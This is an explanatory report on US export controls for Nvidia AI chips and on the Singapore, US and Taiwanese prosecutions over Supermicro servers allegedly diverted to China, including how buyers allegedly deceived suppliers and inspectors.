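# Supermicro servers and the diversion of Nvidia AI hardware to China

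## Which AI servers need an export licence, and what the seller must check

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that designs and builds servers for AI and cloud computing. Many of its servers hold several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of those GPUs. Since October 2022, the United States has required an export licence to ship the more powerful GPUs to China. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular country or user. Prosecutors in Singapore, the United States and Taiwan have since brought cases over servers that buyers allegedly obtained under false pretences. The US case alone concerns about $2.5 billion worth of hardware.

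Nvidia and Supermicro do different jobs, which determines who must check the buyer. Nvidia supplies the GPUs, often eight to a board. Supermicro adds the processors, memory, power supplies and cooling, takes the customer's order and ships the finished machine. Nvidia's direct customer may therefore be Supermicro, while Supermicro deals with the party that claims it will run the server. In the US case, according to prosecutors' account in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026), the buyer placed its purchase orders with the server maker, whose own compliance team was responsible for ensuring that sales complied with export law. Nvidia has the same duties wherever it is the exporter.

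### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, added two categories to its control list, 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The licence requirement applied at first to China and Macau. BIS justified the requirement by arguing that AI models trained on such chips could improve weapons design and speed up military planning.

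The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rejected a commenter's objection that the computer category was too broad because a single controlled chip could bring a whole civilian machine under it. The agency reasoned that without the category, a buyer could get round the chip control by buying the chip inside a larger product. The test is based on the performance of a single chip rather than the machine's total, so a general-purpose server with one H100 is controlled. Servers that belong in other categories because of their encryption functions were already covered by the 2022 rule, through a catch-all clause for anything elsewhere on the control list that met the same performance thresholds. Exporters found the clause hard to apply, so the 2023 rule replaced it with specific paragraphs, all ending in ".z", in nine existing categories.

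The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released that rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. It also made "total processing performance" (TPP) the main measure of a chip. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A data-centre chip falls into the stricter part of category 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (roughly, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining more small chips.

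All the chips in the Supermicro cases are well above the threshold. The US indictment refers to H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The Taiwanese case concerns B300 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), more than three times the threshold. The H200 has the same processing speed and more memory. The B200 and B300 belong to the later, faster Blackwell generation.

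The October 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries in BIS country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Applications for D:5 countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, while most applications for the other countries faced a presumption of approval. The requirement still did not cover Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

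A second change in that rule, at least as important for sellers, required a licence for sales to any company that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer itself was located. BIS made the change because it had seen reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. A seller could no longer tell from an address in Kuala Lumpur alone whether a sale needed a licence.

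These controls still apply after the hardware leaves the United States. Sending a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which needs a licence if the rules require one for the new destination or user. Assembling a server abroad does not remove the licence requirement, because the "foreign direct product" rule extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips and computers made in other countries with US technology.

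### From the AI Diffusion Rule to December 2026

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with tiered exceptions. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but days before that date BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule.

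The announcement neither formally repealed the scheme nor clearly replaced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes continuing doubt after May 2025 about which parts of the rule still applied, including parts that had restated older policy. The doubt had practical consequences for companies with a Chinese parent. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that these companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a dispute over whether they had been free to buy without one for the previous 18 months. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether this gap had existed. The dispute concerned purchases outside China, so it offers little help to anyone accused of shipping servers into China.

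The US has loosened its policy on direct sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January 2026. Officials now review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for hardware with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 and H200 are under both limits, but the B200 and B300 have too much memory bandwidth to qualify, at about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

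Every such sale still needs a licence, with strict conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test each shipment, though it may test only a sample. The Chinese recipient must screen anyone who will use the hardware remotely.

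The easier review covers only exports from the United States, which is the most important limit for a company with Supermicro's supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China, "including exports from abroad", and for Chinese-owned buyers in other countries. The change therefore did not ease the review for an H200 server shipped to China from a warehouse in Taiwan or Malaysia.

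Few chips seem to have gone through the new channel by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Reluctance at the top of the agency is probably not the reason, since three people with knowledge of the matter, cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, said Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

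The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, and adds a licence requirement for shipments of advanced chips, and computers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that goods sent there will be diverted to someone else. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

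### Lawful resale and diversion

The end user is the party that will hold and use the servers, not a distributor that buys them for resale or a shipping company that stores them temporarily. Transshipment means routing goods through an intermediate country. It is an ordinary commercial practice and legal in itself, although a long route can hide where goods are going. Diversion means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities.

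Resale in Southeast Asia was therefore often lawful. A Singapore distributor that bought H100 servers in 2024 and sold them, with truthful paperwork, to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor needed no US licence. It would have needed one to sell them to a customer in Shenzhen or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor. Lying about the end user can be an offence under local law regardless of the US rules, and the Singapore prosecution rests on such an allegation.

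The data centre in Johor could keep the servers and rent computing time on them to a Chinese company. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and had repeated this in 2014. So evidence that a Chinese company used a server in 2024 or 2025 does not by itself show that anyone diverted it.

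The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom by requiring a licence when the seller knows that the hardware will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. That is roughly the combined TPP of 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. In the rule, BIS also commented on whether earlier rental arrangements had been legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those comments contestable.

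### What a seller has reason to know

BIS can impose civil penalties on an exporter that ships a controlled server to China without a licence, even if the exporter did not realise it needed one. Criminal liability requires wilful conduct. A seller's liability is harder to determine when it ships lawfully to one country and the buyer sends the goods on to another. It then depends largely on the seller's "knowledge".

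The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, define "knowledge" broadly. It covers "reason to know" as well as certainty. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials may infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A sales manager who suspects that a customer is a front, and therefore never asks to see its data centre, may have knowledge in the legal sense. The regulations also forbid selling, forwarding or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

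Under BIS's guidance for exporters, a seller who sees no warning signs may rely on what the customer says. If a warning sign appears, the seller must inquire, and should hold the shipment or take the matter to BIS if the answers do not resolve the doubt. Long-standing examples on BIS's list of warning signs include a customer with little business background, a product that does not fit the buyer's line of work, a refusal of routine installation or maintenance, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

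BIS published warning signs specific to AI hardware on 13 May 2025. One is a customer that had never received advanced chips, or computers containing them, before the controls of October 2022. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or floor space to run what it has ordered. The second is more useful because physical capacity is harder to fake than a company registration, but the seller needs good evidence of that capacity, and a lease agreement alone does not prove it.

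### A server's route from California to China

For example, a server with eight H200s might be built in California in April 2025, shipped to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan, sold to a Malaysian company and forwarded to a customer in China. The Department of Justice alleges a similar route in the US case, though it does not name the Southeast Asian country.

A server shipped from California to Taiwan needed no licence if its actual destination was Taiwan or Malaysia. But US rules treat goods that only pass through a country as exports to their final destination, so a shipper who knew the server would end up in China needed a licence before it left California. The seller therefore had to check before shipping who the end user was, where that company's ultimate parent had its headquarters, and at what address the server would run.

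Delivery from Taiwan to Malaysia was a re-export under US law, and again required no licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in a separate Los Angeles case also took the view that shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore did not require licences at the time. A sale to a buyer in Vietnam would have required one, because Vietnam is in group D:1. No government official reviewed the Malaysian sale in advance, so the seller's own inquiry was the main safeguard. The seller had to ask whether the buyer had a working data centre large enough for the order, and whether the quantity made sense for the buyer's business.

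The final shipment, from Malaysia to China, did need a licence, and an application would have faced a presumption of denial. Whoever sent the server onward was first responsible for applying. The maker shared the liability if it knew of the plan when it sold the server. If it learned of the plan afterwards, it could not lawfully keep servicing the server.

Unless the buyer had a US parent, the same sale in December 2026 would need a licence before the server left California, because Malaysia is now one of the five listed countries. BIS would then review the declared end user before delivery, but a false declaration could mislead a licensing officer as easily as a sales department.

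## Checking who the buyer is: the Singapore fraud case

A server maker learns who the end user is mainly from the buyer. Singapore prosecutors accuse officers of several companies there of telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus that their companies would use or keep servers that were really going to someone else. Supermicro is an alleged victim in this case, and the charges are still pending.

### From a tip-off to a US$390 million case

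The inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, Mothership (2025) reported. The investigation covered 22 individuals and companies. Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of Aperia International, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Li Ming is a Chinese national whom police later identified as the controller of another company, Luxuriate Your Life. The supplier had not yet been named, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore charges three after probe into Nvidia server fraud*.

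At a briefing on 3 March, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and for law, said that the American suppliers Dell and Supermicro had sold servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. He said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone further, but he would not speculate. He said they "may contain" Nvidia chips and items under US export controls, and he did not know how many servers there were. Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information, and he warned that the charges might change once it arrived.

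On 6 March prosecutors brought a second count against both Wei and Woon, which techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* describes as conspiring to commit fraud on Supermicro in 2024. On 13 March prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million. That total covers the whole case, including Dell, so it does not show how much Supermicro sold.

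### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally. The Ministry of Home Affairs restated this policy in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* in November 2026, adding that companies should still take such controls into account. Singapore prosecutors therefore could not charge a breach of the US licensing rules, but they could charge a buyer with lying to the company selling the server. Section 424B of the Penal Code punishes fraud by false representation with up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

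Prosecutors must prove that the accused made a statement to the supplier, that it was false, and that they acted dishonestly. In the Aperia case they must also prove that the officers conspired. Shanmugam defined fraud in plain terms as making false statements to get someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. By that definition, it matters whether Supermicro would have refused the order if it had known who would receive the servers. The supplier's emails and order forms are the natural evidence for this.

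Prosecutors can prove fraud without proving that a server reached China. If a buyer promised to be the end user while planning to resell the machines to a company in Malaysia, the promise was false wherever the machines ended up. Prosecutors therefore have less to prove than they would in an export case. A conviction would establish that someone deceived Supermicro about its customer, but it might not establish where the servers went.

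Shanmugam also mentioned customs documents at the briefing, and said that Singapore's own agencies might have been defrauded if declarations about the final destination were inaccurate. The fraud charges police have since described concern statements made to the suppliers.

Police still need foreign records to show that a declaration was false. In its November 2026 statement, the ministry said investigators could not rely on the companies' declarations alone and had to compare them with records from the countries where the servers started and ended their journey. It complained that Supermicro had provided only "limited cooperation" in the inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that prosecutors had not charged by mid-November. *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026) reports that Supermicro had claimed to be cooperating. The ministry did not specify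 which records it had requested or what Supermicro had handed over, so it is hard to judge how much the dispute has hampered the investigation.

### Which defendants allegedly misled which supplier

The part of the case involving Aperia began with Dell and later widened. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with one count of conspiring with Wei and Woon. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), that count concerned only Dell's Singapore branch, which was allegedly told that Aperia International would be the end user.

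By July 2026, the case covered three suppliers and the three companies of the Aperia Group, which are Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). The Singapore Police Force alleges in *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) that company officers Wei, Lim and Woon deceived Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by telling them that one of the group's companies would be the end user. Police had not previously charged any companies in the investigation.

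Li's case is separate and involves only one supplier, Supermicro. He allegedly misled the company twice in November 2023 on behalf of Luxuriate Your Life. Police do not describe him as a member of the Aperia conspiracy.

The counts below come from the police statements, court reporting in Alkhatib (2026), *Nvidia chips case*, and, for the last three defendants, accounts of the police statement of 13 November 2026.

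| Defendant | Fraud counts | Other counts | Supplier allegedly misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei, chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 | 3 of money laundering | Dell, Supermicro, Asus |
| Aaron Woon, head of sales | 8 | 1 of money laundering | Dell, Supermicro, Asus |
| Jenny Lim, chief financial officer | 8 | 1 of money laundering | Dell, Supermicro, Asus |
| Aperia International | 5 | – | Dell, Supermicro and Asus, across the group |
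| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 | – | as above |
| A-Speed Infotech | 1 | – | as above |
| Li Ming | 2 | 3, including fraudulent trading | Supermicro |
| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 | – | Supermicro |
| Shi Bingzhe | – | 41 of money laundering | none named |
| NJ Global Financial | – | 35 of money laundering | none named |
| Superphi | – | 6 of money laundering | none named |

In the largest money-laundering charge, Wei allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a bungalow worth about S$55 million, which he bought between July and October 2024. Police have barred him from disposing of it and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Lim and Woon each allegedly received about S$1.2 million in their personal accounts, including about S$1 million in criminal proceeds. Li's three other counts are fraudulent trading, helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's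 bank account, and abetting a director of another company to neglect his duties.

Wei has pleaded not guilty to all 11 of his charges, according to wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*, and the Aperia Group denies the allegations. Wei's lawyers said in July that he and the three companies would contest every charge. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and stressed that the sales had to comply with the rules of several countries. The US rules did change during the period, and confusion about them might help a defendant who denies acting dishonestly. Such confusion is a weaker answer to the charge that the statements were false, because whether Aperia was going to use the servers itself did not depend on those rules. Li had not indicated a plea when The Edge Singapore reported on the July charges.

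### Shi Bingzhe and the 917 servers

News outlets disagreed on the date of the most recent charges and on the offence. Tan's early report, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026), dated the charges to 12 November 2026, while AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) dated them to 13 November. AsiaOne's opening described the offence as consenting to fraud, but CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) described it as consenting to money laundering by two companies.

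CNA's description matches the police statement, which EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) summarises most fully. Police charged Shi on 13 November under the 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of crime. He was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two firms allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, with reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Shi faces one count per transaction for allegedly consenting to the purchases, and each count carries up to ten years in prison. The next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

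Police have not accused Shi or his firms of lying to a server maker. They also did not name the original supplier of the 917 machines, which could have come from Dell, Supermicro, Asus or a mix of the three, so it would be wrong to count them all as Supermicro servers.

The new charges are relevant to the fraud case, though. If Aperia International told a supplier that it would be the end user and then sold the same machines to Superphi, the sale is good evidence that the statement was false. The new charges also depend on the fraud case, because if the court finds that Aperia committed no fraud, prosecutors will struggle to show that the servers were proceeds of fraud.

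### The reported link to DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a free chatbot in January 2025 that competed with American products despite the US limits on chip sales to China. US officials began investigating whether it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore and elsewhere. In a letter that same month, American lawmakers urged the national security adviser to seek strict licensing requirements for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. The letter singled out Singapore, AsiaOne reports. When prosecutors brought the first charges a few weeks later, local media linked them to DeepSeek.

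Nvidia's accounts also raised suspicion because Singapore made up 22% of billings in one quarter. A billing address shows who receives the invoice, but the goods may go elsewhere. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. That answers the suspicion based on the 22% figure, but it is less helpful on the fraud case, where the machines came from server makers and passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia.

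Officials have not confirmed that any server in the case reached DeepSeek. When a reporter asked Shanmugam about China and DeepSeek, he replied that the servers had gone to Malaysia, as far as was known at the time. He also said that the case was unrelated to the speculation about evading US controls, and that the tip-off had not come from the United States or any other government. Some later reports say the case came to light after the US investigation. That order is correct, but it does not show that the investigation led to the case. When police described Shi's charges twenty months later, they still did not allege any shipment to China. The link to DeepSeek therefore rests on timing and on a US inquiry into the same kind of trade.

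### Malaysia's inquiry and its permit rule

Malaysia opened its own investigation in March 2025 into whether anyone had broken its laws. Malaysia's records matter more than Singapore's for tracing the servers, because only Malaysian authorities could find out whether the machines had since left Malaysia. Shanmugam acknowledged this when he said that Singapore could not see what happened beyond its borders.

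On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that, effective immediately, anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The ministry based the rule on a catch-all clause in the act, which requires people to give at least 30 days' notice before moving an unlisted item that they know or reasonably suspect will be misused. The ministry was also considering adding the chips to its regular control list.

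The permit covers the leg of the journey that Singaporean authorities could not monitor. It came too late to cover the Aperia transactions, which allegedly ended in February 2025. It also relies on exporters to declare their goods truthfully, so a smuggler who declares the servers as something else avoids both the permit and the US licence. The rule does give officers a Malaysian offence to enforce when they find such a shipment.

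### Testing what Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Supermicro

Sellers commonly ask for a signed end-user declaration, which states who will use the goods and where, and often includes a promise not to pass them on. According to techpartner.news, one promise in the Singapore charge sheets was that only the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users" would receive the items.

Police have given unusually specific details about Luxuriate Your Life. They allege that in November 2023 Li told Supermicro that he was an employee of the company and that it would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. The police account doesn't describe how Supermicro checked these statements, so it isn't evidence that Supermicro skipped a check. But a seller can test each statement without relying on the buyer's word.

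Li's job is the simplest to check. The seller can look up the company's directors in Singapore's business register and write to one of them, at an address Li did not supply, to ask whether Li may place orders. This would catch an impostor, but it would do little against someone who secretly runs the company, as Li allegedly did, because a compliant director would vouch for him. Singapore companies must keep a register of the people who control them, but the public cannot search it, so the seller would have to ask the buyer for a copy and compare the names with whoever is actually paying.

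A buyer that intends to keep the servers needs somewhere to run them. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100 such servers need roughly a megawatt, plus cooling. The seller can ask which data centre will house them, then call its operator on an independently found number to confirm that the buyer has reserved the space and power. An engineer can also visit before the servers ship. These checks can show that the buyer could run the servers there, but not that the servers will stay.

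The leasing claim is the most important of the three for export control because, even if true, it means that other companies will use the servers. The seller needs to know who those customers are and whether they will take delivery of the machines. If Luxuriate Your Life kept the servers and customers logged in remotely, it was renting out computing time, which BIS did not treat as an export. If customers took delivery, each became an end user whose ownership the seller had to check. The US rule on Chinese-owned buyers took effect in the same month as Li's alleged statements. The seller could ask for the signed leases, contact the customers directly, and question a buyer that ordered expensive servers but could not name any customers.

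The US Department of Justice describes such questioning in a separate prosecution. The order, placed in October 2023, was supposedly for a company in Thailand. In January 2024, the buyer asked the seller to add two people to an email thread about a compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them had a company based in China, and remarked that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In early February, the chipmaker, whose chips were to go into 600 of the servers, tried to verify the end user in Thailand and failed. This took more effort than reading a list of email recipients, but it tested the buyer's claim outside the buyer's own correspondence.

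A signed declaration does not prove where the servers will end up. A buyer who plans to divert them will sign it too, and an honest buyer may resell them a year later. The declaration is still useful because the case brought by Singapore's prosecutors rests on a specific false statement. If the form names the data centre, the users and their parent companies, the seller can check those details before shipping, and investigators can later compare the declared location with the actual one.

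## Checking where the servers go after delivery: the US and Taiwanese cases

An end-use check is an inspection by the seller or a government to see whether delivered goods are where the buyer said they would be. In December 2024 The Information reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors in New York and in Keelung, Taiwan, have since alleged that people working for the suppliers helped to defeat inspections of Supermicro's customers.

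### Company-1's orders

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant and is not named in the indictment, but it has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

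According to the Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The department calls this buyer Company-1 and does not identify the Chinese customers. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although nobody involved had a licence to export them there.

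Supermicro had to approve each allocation of servers internally. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives got these approvals with false records and messages that presented Company-1 as the end user. The Singapore charges also concern false statements about the end user, but in that case outside buyers allegedly deceived the supplier, whereas in this one a Supermicro founder allegedly took part. A compliance officer with doubts about a customer would normally ask the sales staff who deal with it, which in this case would have meant asking people allegedly involved in the plan.

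As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. If this account is right, the warning signs were visible in Supermicro's own sales records, and spotting them was easier than keeping a hold in place when a board member opposed it.

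### How much hardware went to China

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They did not put a value on the servers diverted outside that period.

Prosecutors have not said that every server Company-1 bought ended up in China, but many reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), for example, gives it as the value of the technology that the three men allegedly conspired to send to China. The real total diverted could be well above $510 million, because that figure covers only a few weeks and prosecutors describe Company-1 as a pass-through.

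### Replicas in a rented warehouse

Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for inspections by filling storage sites with thousands of dummy servers (non-working replicas) after the real machines had left for China. They also allege that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

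The Commerce Department did its own check in December 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it by attaching serial-number labels to the machines and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them at work. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit. That the replicas were reused suggests the August audit had not exposed them. It is less clear whether the replicas fooled the officer, because the Department of Justice describes the display only as an attempt to pass the inspection.

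Counting boxes and reading labels could not verify the servers, because anyone with access to a label can move it to another machine. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas at once. A working server can report the serial numbers of its main board and GPUs, which the inspector can compare with the factory's records. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs also contain a secret key, installed during manufacture, that a chip can use to prove its identity. Copying the serial number does not reveal this key. The inspector has to choose which boxes to open, because the buyer could otherwise present a few real servers for inspection and keep the replicas out of the check.

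The storage site was a warning sign in itself. AI servers lose value quickly as newer chips come out, so a buyer with a real use for them has little reason to leave them boxed in a warehouse. An auditor could also have checked the size of the orders against the electricity supply. A server with eight H100s cost about $266,000 in 2023, according to a Supermicro purchase order described in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Even at twice that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 4,700 servers, which at roughly 10 kilowatts each would need 47 megawatts before cooling. Few data centres in the region could supply that much to one tenant, and the auditor could have asked the local power company about any that claimed to.

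Even a good inspection only shows where a server is on that day. The buyer can ship it away the following week, so the seller needs repeat visits or regular automatic reports from the running machine. The August audit also came about three months after the $510 million worth of shipments in April and May, so it could only have stopped later sales.

### One guilty plea and two open cases

The March indictment charged each man with three conspiracies. Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, while conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each.

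Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under a plea deal, one more than he originally faced. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, based on a court filing, gives the additional count as conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives it as obstruction of justice, which is a different offence. The Reuters version is probably right because it is based on the filing. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

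The plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but prosecutors must still use other evidence to prove what Liaw knew. Sun could testify for them, but neither AsiaOne nor Constantin reports that he has agreed to.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. The other two reports on Sun's plea do not mention the new date, so it is best treated as provisional. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had still not appeared in court by October.

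### A Thai order that never shipped

The separate US prosecution over servers supposedly meant for a Thai company probably also concerns Supermicro. Prosecutors do not name the seller, but CRN matched the model number on a purchase order to a Supermicro server with eight GPUs. The order, dated 29 December 2023, was for 232 servers costing $61,788,560 in total.

After the chipmaker's staff voiced suspicions, the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the buyer's partial payment. In April 2024 one of the three defendants, Tommy Shad English, allegedly tried again, requesting 500 H100 GPUs for a different Thai company and supplying a certificate that named it as the end user. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers never received GPUs from it.

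The two US cases involved similar cover stories and, if CRN is right, the same server maker, but they had very different results. In the Thai case, outsiders told the cover story, and the seller's staff had no reason to protect them. The buyer also needed approval from a second company, which made its own inquiries. This is some evidence that ordinary checks work against outsiders, though a refused buyer can look for another supplier.

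### Taiwan's 130 servers

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in a case involving 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rules the defendants allegedly evaded. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and intended use, and agree not to resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both Nvidia and Supermicro also had to inspect the site.

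The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller. Prosecutors have not disclosed how the company got on to the whitelist. Flying Tiger ordered the servers through Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, and declared that it would install them in Taiwan, in space rented from the data-centre operator Chief Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing a Digitimes account of the indictment, reports that ordering through a distributor allegedly kept Supermicro from looking into parts of Flying Tiger's business.

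Chief Telecom did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers, and prosecutors say the defendants knew it. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the order needed about 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. The site inspection should have revealed the shortfall, but an Nvidia distribution manager surnamed Chang (not the Supermicro manager in the US case) and a Supermicro employee allegedly took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and hid that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that Chang then recorded the inspection as complete. He allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the order, and Supermicro agreed to the sale.

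Prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" who authorised the release of the GPUs, according to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Authorities detained him in July, and Bloomberg has been unable to reach him since. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing.

Unlike the replicas in the US case, the data centre in Taiwan was real. The visitors needed to know how much of it Flying Tiger could use, which they could not learn from a tour. Asking the operator, Chief Telecom, might not have settled this, because one of its project managers is also among the defendants, and SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* reports that the group used a fictitious lease to pass the review. An inspector would have done better to count the free racks, check the capacity of the power lines feeding them, and confirm the lease with someone at Chief Telecom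 whom neither the buyer nor the sales staff had suggested.

Flying Tiger allegedly took the servers in three transactions:

| Servers in the transaction | Alleged outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 | The original buyer could not pay, so Albatron's chief executive found one in China |
| 64 | Together with the 2 above, reached China: 50 through Indonesia and 16 directly |
| 64 | 8 reached China through Japan and Hong Kong, and authorities in Taiwan stopped 56 |

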